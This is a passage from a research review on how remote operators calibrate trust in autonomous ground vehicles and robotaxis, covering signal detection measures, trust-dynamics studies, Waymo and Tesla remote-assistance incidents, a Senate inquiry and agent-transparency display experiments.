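An operator who knows that their information is incomplete can look for more before acting, so gaps in what they see do not have to lead to misplaced trust. Trust becomes misplaced when the operator fills a gap with a wrong explanation, or takes the lack of an explanation as a sign that the vehicle has failed.

### From a wrong reading to overtrust

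Suppose a UGV on a track cut into a hillside slows to walking pace because its position estimate is becoming less certain. It is also drifting towards the downhill edge. The operator sees deep ruts ahead and concludes that the vehicle has slowed for them. Nothing on the screen contradicts this, so the operator turns to another vehicle for 40 seconds, and in that time one wheel goes over the edge.

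The wrong explanation was harmful because it led the operator to stop checking. If the operator had kept watching, they would probably have seen the drift in time to stop the vehicle.

The same mistake can also pass unnoticed. If the software had recovered its position, the vehicle would have crossed the ruts safely. The operator would have counted this as another success, trusted the vehicle a little more and checked it a little less next time.

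### From an unexplained action to undertrust

Now suppose the vehicle stops on a dry, apparently clear track and begins to reverse. Its laser scanner has detected a wire that the compressed video does not show. Reversing is correct, but the operator sees no reason for it, takes over and drives forward. At best, the operator notices the wire and has lost only a minute, but at worst the wire wraps around an axle, which would not have happened without the takeover.

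An operator who takes over also misses evidence that could have corrected their mistake, because they never learn what the vehicle would have done. If the manual driving goes well, they may even conclude that the vehicle needed help. Undertrust can therefore persist without any failure by the vehicle. Overtrust is more likely to end in a failure that the operator can see, because an operator who lets the vehicle continue finds out whether it copes.

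### When confidence costs more than ignorance

An operator who knows they don't understand a halt has a reason to check, but one who is confident in a wrong explanation sees no reason to. Suppose that one halt in ten needs help, and that the operator can ask the vehicle for its reason, which takes a minute and always produces a true answer. Taking over a vehicle in trouble takes five minutes, but leaving it until it gets stuck loses 50.

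An operator who confidently reads every halt as harmless never asks, and loses an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes per halt. One who admits to not knowing asks every time, and loses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 minutes. The confident operator would lose less time only if at least 98 per cent of halts were harmless. With the original figures, asking saves time only if the answer takes less than 4.5 minutes to obtain.

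Operators cannot judge how well they are performing by how confident they feel, since the viewers in Cohen and colleagues' study and the novices in Jiang and colleagues' study were confident despite performing poorly.

### Separating reading from willingness

Operators may intervene too often because they are poor at recognizing which vehicles need help, or because they recognize them well but are reluctant to take a chance. Better information should help in the first case, but in the second the operator may need more experience of the vehicle or different orders. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, measures operators' ability to recognize which vehicles need help separately from their reluctance to take chances.

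The theory assumes that each stop gives the operator an impression of trouble, and that the operator intervenes when this impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Stops where the vehicle needs help tend to give stronger impressions than stops where it doesn't, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of stop, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive criterion means that the operator intervenes only when the impression is stronger than that midpoint.

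d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of stops needing help in which the operator intervenes, and F is the same share for harmless stops. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.2) is −0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The formulas assume that the operator's impressions of both kinds of stop follow normal curves with the same spread.

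Suppose two operators each supervise 200 stops, of which 20 need help. (The case is invented.)

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in the 20 stops needing help | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
| Interventions in the other 180 stops | 36 (20%) | 9 (5%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.82 |
| Share of interventions that were unnecessary | 69% | 47% |
| Correct decisions overall | 80% | 90.5% |

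A and B read the vehicle almost equally well, but B is much more willing to let it run. More than two-thirds of A's interventions are unnecessary because harmless stops are nine times as common as stops that need help. A intervenes in 20 per cent of the 180 harmless stops, or 36, and in 80 per cent of the 20 that need help, or 16. If half of the 200 stops had needed help, the same rates would have produced 80 useful interventions and 20 unnecessary ones.

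The last row of the table is a poor guide to which operator is better. An operator who never intervened would be correct in 90 per cent of the stops, a higher score than A's, but would help none of the 20 vehicles in trouble.

Which of the two has the better threshold depends on what each error costs. A helps six more vehicles than B, at the price of 27 more unnecessary interventions. A's results are therefore better if failing to help a vehicle costs more than 4.5 times as much as an unnecessary intervention, and B's are better if it costs less. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard idea of an optimal criterion, which gives the highest expected value. If correct decisions cost nothing, it works out here as:

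best c = ln(9 ÷ k) ÷ d′

The 9 is the ratio of harmless stops to stops needing help, k is how many times worse it is to miss a vehicle that needs help than to intervene unnecessarily, and ln is the natural logarithm. A's criterion is best when k is 9, and B's is best when k is about 2.3. The same habit of waiting could therefore be appropriate on a training ground but far too trusting within sight of an enemy.

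*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) proposes something similar for people working with an alarm system and assesses their reliance and compliance by how far their thresholds are from zero and from the optimum. But a threshold measures behaviour, so it can reflect an operator's orders as well as their trust.

An experiment on automated target recognition suggests that response bias and sensitivity can change separately. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, telling participants about the system's response bias affected their own response bias but had no significant effect on their sensitivity.

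Researchers also need enough stops of the rarer kind. With only 20 stops needing help, each d′ in the table has a margin of error of about ±0.65, and each criterion about half that. With these counts, researchers can show that A and B have different thresholds, but they could easily miss a moderate difference in how well the two read the vehicle.

### Capability, intent and understanding

People's willingness to rely on a robot depends partly on what they think it is trying to do. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala et al., 2019) tested this online with 400 people and a simulated search drone. In each round, participants could let the drone choose between two search areas or give up three points to choose themselves. The researchers varied how well the drone handled bad weather and how much risk it took to find more targets. After five rounds,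 participants decided whether to rely on the drone for mapping and firefighting, without seeing how those tasks turned out.

Among the half of participants who knew they were dealing with a robot, those who rated the drone as more capable were more likely to leave the choice to it. When the drone seemed to favor risk, people who preferred the riskier option were more likely to leave the choice to it, and those who preferred the safer option were less likely to. A model that included overall trust, capability and risk preference predicted people's decisions better than a single rating of overall trust.

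The other half thought another person was choosing for the drone. They reported higher trust than the first group, but were not significantly more likely to leave the choice unchanged.

The experiment also produced a kind of overtrust. One version of the drone was weak and cautious, so it tended to pick the safer area and often succeeded. About a third of the people who thought it was a robot judged it highly capable, as did more than 60 per cent of those who thought a person was in charge. A UGV that avoids difficult ground could build a misleadingly good record in the same way.

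In the drone study, "intention" meant a general taste for risk, which participants inferred from choices and results on a web page. The study did not test reading a manoeuvre from video, which is a different skill.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers who supervise software that sets routes for trains. All had at least five years' experience with it. The software does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict its actions from experience, as a UGV operator may also have to. A signaller who expects a bad decision can set the route before the software does, or switch the software off for one stretch of track.

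During 90-minute observations, signallers spent between 1 and 19 per cent of their time intervening, with wide differences even between people handling almost identical traffic. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. The low-intervention group said they better understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions, and gave it higher ratings for feedback, predictability and overall trust. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was, although laboratory studies had usually found competence and reliability to matter most.

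With 13 people and dozens of comparisons, chance could explain some of these differences. The signallers also rated their own understanding, which nobody tested, and the comparison did not consider whether each intervention was necessary. Someone who rarely intervenes may understand the software well or only think they do.

The signallers who spent the most time on things other than signalling were more likely to find the software easy to understand, and to assume it was right when they were unsure about a decision. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this may matter for complacency. A sense of understanding the vehicle could help an operator avoid needless takeovers, but it could also keep them from noticing that the vehicle is drifting towards the edge.

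### How trust changes with experience

People can gain or lose trust in a machine just by watching it from a distance. In *Remotely seeing is believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) showed about 80 people half-hour videos of self-driving cars. Some watched cars driving well, and others watched cars make mistakes such as changing into the wrong lane or turning into traffic. Average trust, measured with an 18-item questionnaire, rose after the good driving and fell after the bad.

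Both groups rated autonomous vehicles in general, and the vehicles' abilities were the same whichever video people had seen, so at least one group's trust did not match those abilities. Remote operators also see a selective sample, and an operator who looks at a vehicle only when it requests help sees mostly problems. Unlike operators, participants in this study were not responsible for a vehicle, and they could see each other's reactions in a group chat, which may have amplified the changes in trust.

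A week later, participants watched either a power plant or a robotic assembly line working well. Jin and colleagues had expected people who saw bad driving to trust the new system less. Among the assembly-line viewers, those who had seen bad driving trusted it more, perhaps because the first video had lowered their expectations. The power-plant viewers showed no such difference, so this contrast effect remains uncertain.

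A single failure can outweigh several successes. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), 11 students supervised a simulated robot picking items from shelves. They watched it through its cameras while tracking a moving ball on another screen, and rated their trust on an 11-point scale after each of 60 attempts. Trust averaged 7.37 after a success, 7.03 after the robot asked for help, 6.6 after a failure and 6.17 after the student interrupted the robot.

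Students may have interrupted because their trust was already low, so the averages alone don't show that interrupting lowers it. The researchers' fitted model takes earlier trust into account:

next trust = 0.92 × current trust + effect of the latest event

For hard items, the effect is 0.78 for a success, −0.43 for a failure and 0.52 for a request for help; for an interruption on any item, it is −0.12. Starting from 7, one failure reduces trust to about 6.0, and the robot then needs four successes in a row to bring trust back to 7. An interruption from the same starting point reduces trust to about 6.3, even though the robot has not failed. This fits the idea that undertrust sustains itself, but the doubt that prompted the interruption may also have lowered the rating. A request for help barely changes trust that starts at 7, and raises trust only when it starts below about 6.5.

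People differ in how their trust responds to good and bad performance. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Participants adjusted how widely the robots spread out, solved subtraction problems, and recorded each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The researchers described each person's trust with one equation for when the robots did better than expected and another for when they did worse, then grouped people with similar equations.

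About 59 per cent of participants responded in a fairly balanced way, which the researchers called "ambivalent". Another 33 per cent were "pessimistic", meaning quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8 per cent were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. These types are tentative because the optimistic group contains only about four people and, in the fitted equations for the pessimistic group, better performance lowers trust, which is hard to reconcile with the label. People also did not always respond the same way in their second session as in their first, so an operator's reaction to one failure may not predict their reaction to the next.

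### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

A questionnaire is the most direct way to measure an attitude, but a trust score alone cannot reveal overtrust, because a high score is appropriate for a system that deserves it. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of pilots' weather decisions, nonetheless interprets high scores on a common 12-item scale as overtrust. Jin and colleagues also cite evidence that this scale is biased towards positive answers, and that people judge many items on standard questionnaires irrelevant to the system they are rating.

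Calibration concerns how trust compares with capability in particular conditions, but *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports that many studies still ask for one overall rating. Such a rating can hide large differences between conditions. The railway signallers' overall trust in the software was neutral, but they all agreed that it performed well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption.

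Asking for a probability is more useful because researchers can check it. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a framework that compares a person's estimate of an AI's chance of success with the true value. If an operator gives a vehicle a 95 per cent chance of getting through deep mud and it succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts, the operator overtrusts it in mud by 35 percentage points. However, asking often enough to follow changes in trust interrupts the work. Williams and colleagues paused the simulation whenever a participant had gone 45 seconds without a report, which would be unacceptable with a real, moving vehicle.

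Behaviour is easier to record during a mission. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI decision aids, measures reliance in cases where a person initially disagrees with the AI. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person does not adopt. In remote supervision, over-reliance would roughly be the share of stops needing help in which the operator leaves the vehicle alone, and under-reliance the share of harmless stops in which the operator intervenes. Operator A scores 20 per cent on both measures, while operator B scores 50 per cent on over-reliance and 5 per cent on under-reliance.

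These figures describe reliance but do not explain it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in much the same way. Mangalindan and Srivastava's model shows why this is a problem. For a hard item and a student with a trust level of 7, it predicts a 67 per cent chance that the student will leave the robot alone when engagement in the ball-tracking task is 5 out of 10, and an 87 per cent chance when it is 8. An observer who saw only the interventions might wrongly conclude that the busier student trusted the robot more.

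Bodily signals could provide a continuous measure of trust without interrupting the operator. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. Their 12 participants remotely monitored a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The system was right 67 or 84 per cent of the time, depending on the session. Each participant completed four sessions and rated their trust on a slider every 45 seconds, which produced 2,304 ratings in total.

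The researchers combined the signals with mouse clicks and background questionnaires to predict the ratings. On trials held out of the fitting, the predictions accounted for 64 per cent of the variation, with a typical error of 13 per cent of the scale. These trials came from the same people and sessions as the rest, so the predictions may have relied partly on who tended to give high ratings and on which days. The people running a control room would need to know whether the model works for new people, but Rindfuss and colleagues did not test this.

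The signals are also hard to interpret. A faster heartbeat may reflect workload or excitement as easily as distrust. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, a driving study of young men, found that gaze, physiology and response time did not reduce to a single measure of trust. Because Rindfuss and colleagues trained their model to predict slider ratings, its predictions can reproduce any errors people make in judging their own trust. The model was also less accurate for participants whose ratings changed sharply, although a supervisor would most want to detect sudden changes in trust.

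## What has happened in real operations when operators judged wrongly?

An operator's misjudgement in real operations usually becomes public only if it causes a crash, breaks a law or comes up in an interview. The public record rarely includes the operator's screen, whereas researchers running an experiment can see what the participant saw and know the right answer. The best-documented cases involve robotaxis and search robots, not UGVs on military missions.

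### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that order other traffic to halt. An empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, the largest American operator, was approaching from the opposite direction. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, set out what happened next in a preliminary account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

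1. The robotaxi stopped for the bus. No other vehicle had yet done so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The robotaxi sent Waymo's remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the robotaxi's right.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The robotaxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

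There was no crash. The account does not make clear whether the second or third step came first, although Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question.

The agent answered wrongly, and the robotaxi set off after receiving the answer. The NTSB has not published what the agent's screen showed, how long the agent looked at it, or whether the question came with any indication of what the robotaxi would do after a "No".

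The agent therefore misjudged the scene, but it is unclear whether they also misread the robotaxi's intent. The question was about the bus, and a person could answer it correctly without knowing the robotaxi's plan. The agent may have understood that a "No" would send the car past the bus, or may have seen the task as labelling a picture. People have more reason to check their answer if they know it will let a stopped car move.

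Transmission delay probably does not explain the mistake. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and a picture that old would still have shown the stop arms. A blocked view is more plausible, because the first three cars passed between the robotaxi and the bus. The traffic may also have misled the agent, since cars driving past a bus suggest that its signals are off. That is weak evidence in Austin, where human drivers commit more than 10,000 violations a year around the district's buses, according to a Waymo statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

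The agent may also have hurried. Waymo measures its agents' performance by correctness and handling time, and a typical exchange lasts only seconds. But no direct evidence yet supports any of these explanations.

Waymo's earlier failures around school buses were caused by software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again because the software calculated that they might be in the bus's way. The fault appeared with a software release in August 2025, and Waymo had corrected it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Two months later, the robotaxi on East Oltorf Street drove on after a person wrongly answered the query it had sent while waiting.

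The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News reported in January, when the investigation opened, that it could take 12 to 14 months. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will examine whether the November correction was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the correction, while Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The query is not a finding of fault, and it does not explain the agent's answer.

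### Advice that the car may reject

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the company intends remote assistance to work. A car sends a question, an agent from a common pool answers it, and the software can use or reject the answer. Agents do not watch cars continuously. About 70 are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

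A car's ability to reject an agent's advice protects against some errors better than others. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as happened in an example Waymo cites. But if the software asks about a bus's signals because it cannot classify them, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. That may be what happened in Austin, although Waymo says its cars also ask for help when they could confidently proceed. A check for collisions might not have stopped the car either, because passing the bus was illegal even if the road ahead was clear.

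### Tesla's collisions under remote driving

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive. Tesla told the senator in its letter that this is a last resort, used after advice, a changed route or a short nudge forwards or backwards has failed. An operator may take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and may not exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Operators connect only when software assigns them to a car that needs help, so they may not have seen how it got into difficulty.

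UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports a count by the news site Electrek, based on Tesla's filings with NHTSA. Five of the 36 robotaxi incident reports describe a collision after a remote operator had taken control. Motorhead (2026) still put the number at five on 24 November in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article on NHTSA's latest data.

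| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move on. The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
| January 2026, Austin | The operator took over to help with navigation and hit a construction barrier. | 9 mph (14 km/h) |
| May 2026, Houston | The car needed help leaving a cul-de-sac, went onto a grass slope and hit a tree stump. | 2 mph (3 km/h) |
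| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. It hit the SUV as it moved forward. | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was passing between a utility pole and a dumpster in an alley, and hit the dumpster. | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) |

The details of the Houston case come from 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of Tesla's filing. In the first two cases, the vehicle carried a safety monitor but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

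All five cars hit stationary objects, which suggests that the operators had trouble judging clearance. Video delay could have contributed to the faster collisions. With a half-second delay, a car moving at 9 mph would be 2 metres further ahead than it appeared. At 0.4 mph the difference would be only 9 centimetres, so the operator in Dallas more likely misjudged the gap. The published summaries do not describe what any of the operators could see.

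Tesla's letter lists limits on remote driving, including caps on speed and acceleration and a connection check. It does not mention whether the car's own collision avoidance can override the operator, as collision avoidance can in the shared-control systems described earlier.

The software's intent matters much less once an operator is driving. Trust mattered earlier, when somebody concluded that the car could not get out by itself. That was reasonable in the first case, because the safety monitor had already failed to get the car moving. In the other cases, it is unclear from the summaries whether the software would have found a way out if the operator had waited.

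Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how risky these takeovers are, because the company does not disclose how many there have been. Five collisions would be a rate of 1 in 100 if there had been 500 takeovers, and 1 in 10,000 if there had been 50,000. Takeovers account for 5 of the 36 incident reports, but that share does not show the risk per takeover. Remote operators probably drive only a tiny part of the fleet's total distance, which would make five collisions look like a lot, but they take over in awkward places where any driver is more likely to hit something. A fair comparison would need the number of takeovers, the distance driven in them, and the results of other ways of recovering similarly stuck cars.

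The five collisions do not show that Waymo's arrangement is safer, either, because a crash count would miss a wrong answer that leads to no collision, like the one in Austin. Investigators could reconstruct that case from video, and the bus carried cameras meant to catch vehicles that pass its stop arms.

### What the Senate inquiry established

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to each of seven companies that run autonomous vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that all seven refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. Waymo wrote that the figure was a trade secret and not material to judging its software. May Mobility argued that companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead.

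Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, with Philippine rather than US driving licences. The report raises the possibility that the agent in the Austin case lacked a US licence or received an outdated picture. But that agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

Typical one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox reported 333, while Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. According to the senator's office, no research or federal standard identifies how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Tesla's missing figure matters most, because delayed video is more dangerous when an operator is steering than when an operator is answering a question.

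Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. One case shows that the safeguard can fail, but isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

The inquiry established little about what remote staff can see. Its 14 questions covered topics such as licences, shifts, drug tests and cybersecurity, but not what appears on the operator's screen. Zoox volunteered that its staff can see what the vehicle senses and what it intends to do. May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices the vehicle proposes, which implies that they see the proposal first.

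Waymo and Tesla were asked to report every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Waymo declined, citing confidentiality, and Tesla did not address the question in its letter of 26 March. Two of Tesla's five collisions had happened by then, but the public learned of them only in May, when NHTSA released the unredacted reports.

### Search robots, with and without an operator

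Unlike the robotaxi cases, the study by Robinson and colleagues includes a comparison with what the robots did when nobody intervened. It dates from December 2022 and covers 16 missions based on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects. Four were hour-long cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. The other 12 were half-hour missions on a test course in Brisbane, arranged in pairs. In the first mission of each pair, an operator led three or four ground robots through the course. In the second, the operator watched the robots search it by themselves and only confirmed the objects they found.

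| Six missions of each kind | Operator could intervene | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average wait before the operator reviewed a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

Seven of the nine extra objects came from one pair of missions, in which the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. The robots got stuck there when alone and found 7 objects, compared with 14 when an operator could help. The scores were closer in the other pairs, and in the last pair the robots found all 16 objects with or without an operator. The operator therefore helped mainly when the robots met something they could not handle. The difference between two and three safety events is too small to support any conclusion about safety.

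The operators could trust the robots too little or too much. One expected the robots' chosen paths to leave too little time to cover the course, and was surprised when they covered it quickly. In another mission without intervention, a legged robot walked into a grassy area and fell. The operator had seen it heading there and thought he might have prevented the fall by taking over.

The most serious example of undertrust is the cave run that one operator recalled, in which he and his colleagues distrusted the software, took control and rolled the robots over. The run was not one of the 12 controlled missions, and it is unclear from the interview whether the robots would have got through by themselves. The operator said the software had improved since, so distrusting it may have been more reasonable at the time than it seemed in hindsight. Either way, the operators overestimated their ability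 to drive the robots over that ground remotely.

Despite their experience, the operators found some of the robots' behaviour hard to understand. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the robots' limited communication of their intent and errors may have caused unnecessary interventions. They base this on interviews and did not test whether displaying the robots' plans would have reduced these interventions.

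### Which failures could better observability have prevented?

The operators in the cave might have left the robots alone if they had seen a planned route and good evidence that the robots could follow it. If the route was bad, seeing it would have confirmed the operators' doubts, and they would still have had to drive the robots out.

Tesla's operators probably needed a better view of the space around the car more than an explanation of what the software intended. Drivers using Nielsen and colleagues' combined display, which gives such a view, had far fewer collisions. A stated reason for the halt could have helped earlier, if it had pointed to a solution other than remote driving.

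In Austin, a second camera or a replay of the previous few seconds might have led the agent to the right answer if traffic hid the bus's stop arms. If the agent overlooked arms that were in plain view, more video would have helped little, but a notice that the car would drive past the bus after a "No" might have made the agent check again.

Anyone who read the software's reason for moving in Waymo's earlier school bus failures could easily have seen the mistake, because the car was setting off to get out of the bus's way while the stop arms were still out. But Waymo's agents see a car only when it asks for help, and the recall report mentions no such request, so no agent would have seen the reason even if it had been displayed.

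## Which displays help operators understand intent, and at what cost?

A vehicle's software holds its destination, next manoeuvre and planned path, so an interface can display them instead of making the operator infer them from video. The vehicle's reasons and predictions are harder to display, because designers must first make the software report them in a form that people can use. Each item added to the display takes time to read and may be wrong. Much of the evidence on what operators gain from such displays comes from simulations by the US Army Research Laboratory, mostly with students as operators.

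### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out the model behind most of this work in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their model has three levels, adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 gives the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 gives its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 gives the machine's predicted outcome, the chance of success and any uncertainty.

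For the vehicle that halted at the puddle on the forest track, the three levels might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Level | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| 1. State and plan | "Halted, planning detour." A dashed line on the map leaves the track to the right and rejoins it 30 metres on. |
| 2. Reasons | "Water ahead, depth unknown. Limit 40 cm." The puddle is shaded on the video. |
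| 3. Predictions | "Detour adds 2 minutes. Expected to succeed in 9 of 10 cases. Slope on right bank uncertain." |

Level 1 covers the vehicle's goal, manoeuvre and path, and level 2 covers the reason for them. Level 3 goes beyond intent and covers whether the vehicle can do what it is trying to do.

In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and an operator may not need all of them. An operator short of time might approve the detour after seeing only the proposed path and its chance of success. The reason for the detour becomes important when the operator has information the software lacks, for example that another vehicle drove through the same puddle an hour ago.

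In their model, Chen and colleagues expect transparency to help operators accept good plans more often and bad ones less often. They do not predict that it will raise trust, which should fall if a display reveals that a vehicle is unreliable. They also expect more information to increase the operator's workload, although software can offset some of this by doing calculations that the operator would otherwise do mentally.

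Their report collects ideas for displays that operators can read quickly. One control interface draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms it. Another design enlarges the icons of vehicles that could reach a target sooner and fades the icons of vehicles that lack the right equipment, so the operator can see why the software passed over the nearest vehicle.

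Uncertainty is harder to display. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds of success rise from 19:1 to 99:1. A vehicle with a 95 per cent chance of crossing a bank fails five times as often as one with a 99 per cent chance, but an operator glancing at the two numbers could easily treat them as the same.

### What people learned from each level

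Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the three levels with a simulated UGV accompanying soldiers on foot. The 45 participants, all students, watched an icon move along a fixed route on a map. They had no video and no control over the vehicle. The researchers divided them into three groups of 15:

- The first group saw coloured icons for the current state of the vehicle's sensing, battery, mechanics and communications.
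- The second also saw zones on the map that explained changes in that state, such as difficult terrain, radio jamming or possible shelling.
- The third also saw the state the vehicle expected to be in at the end of the route, and faded zones where the information was uncertain.

The researchers repeatedly asked participants what was happening. On the four questions used to compare all three groups, average scores were 78, 78 and 76 per cent, and no two groups differed significantly. Adding reasons and predictions therefore did not measurably help or hinder people in following the vehicle's basic state.

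The question closest to intent was why the vehicle's resources had just fallen. The first group scored 31 per cent on it, the second 86 and the third 79. Boyce and colleagues reasonably left this question out of the three-group comparison because the first group's display did not contain the answer, so that group's only correct reply was "I don't know". If the researchers scored the question that way, participants whose display gave no reasons admitted that they did not know only about a third of the time, and otherwise mostly gave a cause that the display could not have told them.

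Trust rose in the second group, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale from 11 to 77, and fell slightly in the other two. The difference in change between the groups was just significant (p = 0.045), but comparisons between individual groups were not, and there was no such difference on a second trust questionnaire. Self-reported workload was about the same in all three groups.

Participants seem to have made little use of the predictions. When asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people in the third group named the current-status icons and nobody named the predicted ones. Participants had no decisions to make, so they had little reason to look ahead. Boyce and colleagues say the study is better suited as a pilot because the groups were so small.

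A later experiment with a redesigned display had clearer results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the laboratory's work, reports that each participant used four versions of the display while watching a simulated environment for threats. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better with all three levels than with the first two. They also trusted it most with all three, and reported no more workload. Adding markers of uncertainty brought no further benefit.

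Showing uncertainty did seem to help people who had to choose between plans. The same review describes two experiments in which students managed several unmanned vehicles defending a base, with software proposing the plans. In the first, they made the best choices when the display included predictions and uncertainty, and they took no longer to decide. The second separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Students again performed best when the display showed everything, but they took significantly longer to decide. An operator choosing between two detours can use uncertainty about a slope to pick the safer one, but an operator who only monitors the vehicle can do little with that information.

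### Reasons as a check on bad advice

In those experiments, the software gave accurate extra information about itself. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether giving reasons also helps people notice when software is giving bad advice. Sixty participants supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a UGV and a drone. A software agent suggested 18 route changes over three missions, 12 of them right and 6 wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander.

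One group of 20 received only the suggestion. Another also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third received the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. Everyone had enough information to make the right choice without the agent, because map icons marked possible hazards and the commander's messages made clear whether each hazard was real or had cleared.

| First experiment, averages per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
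|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When the agent gave no reason, people accepted more than half of its bad suggestions. Wright and colleagues treat this as complacency, meaning that people let the agent decide when they should have checked. Giving the reason cut the number accepted by about two-thirds, with no significant increase in workload. The reason probably helped because participants could compare it with the commander's messages. Anyone who had just read that the fog had cleared could see that the agent was relying on outdated information.

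Judging by the signal detection measures, participants who received a reason were better at telling bad suggestions from good ones and more willing to overrule the agent. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4 without a reason and 2.2 with one, while the criterion fell from 0.79 to 0.23. With the age of the report added, sensitivity was 1.7 and the criterion was 0.69. These values are rough because they come from group averages instead of each person's answers.

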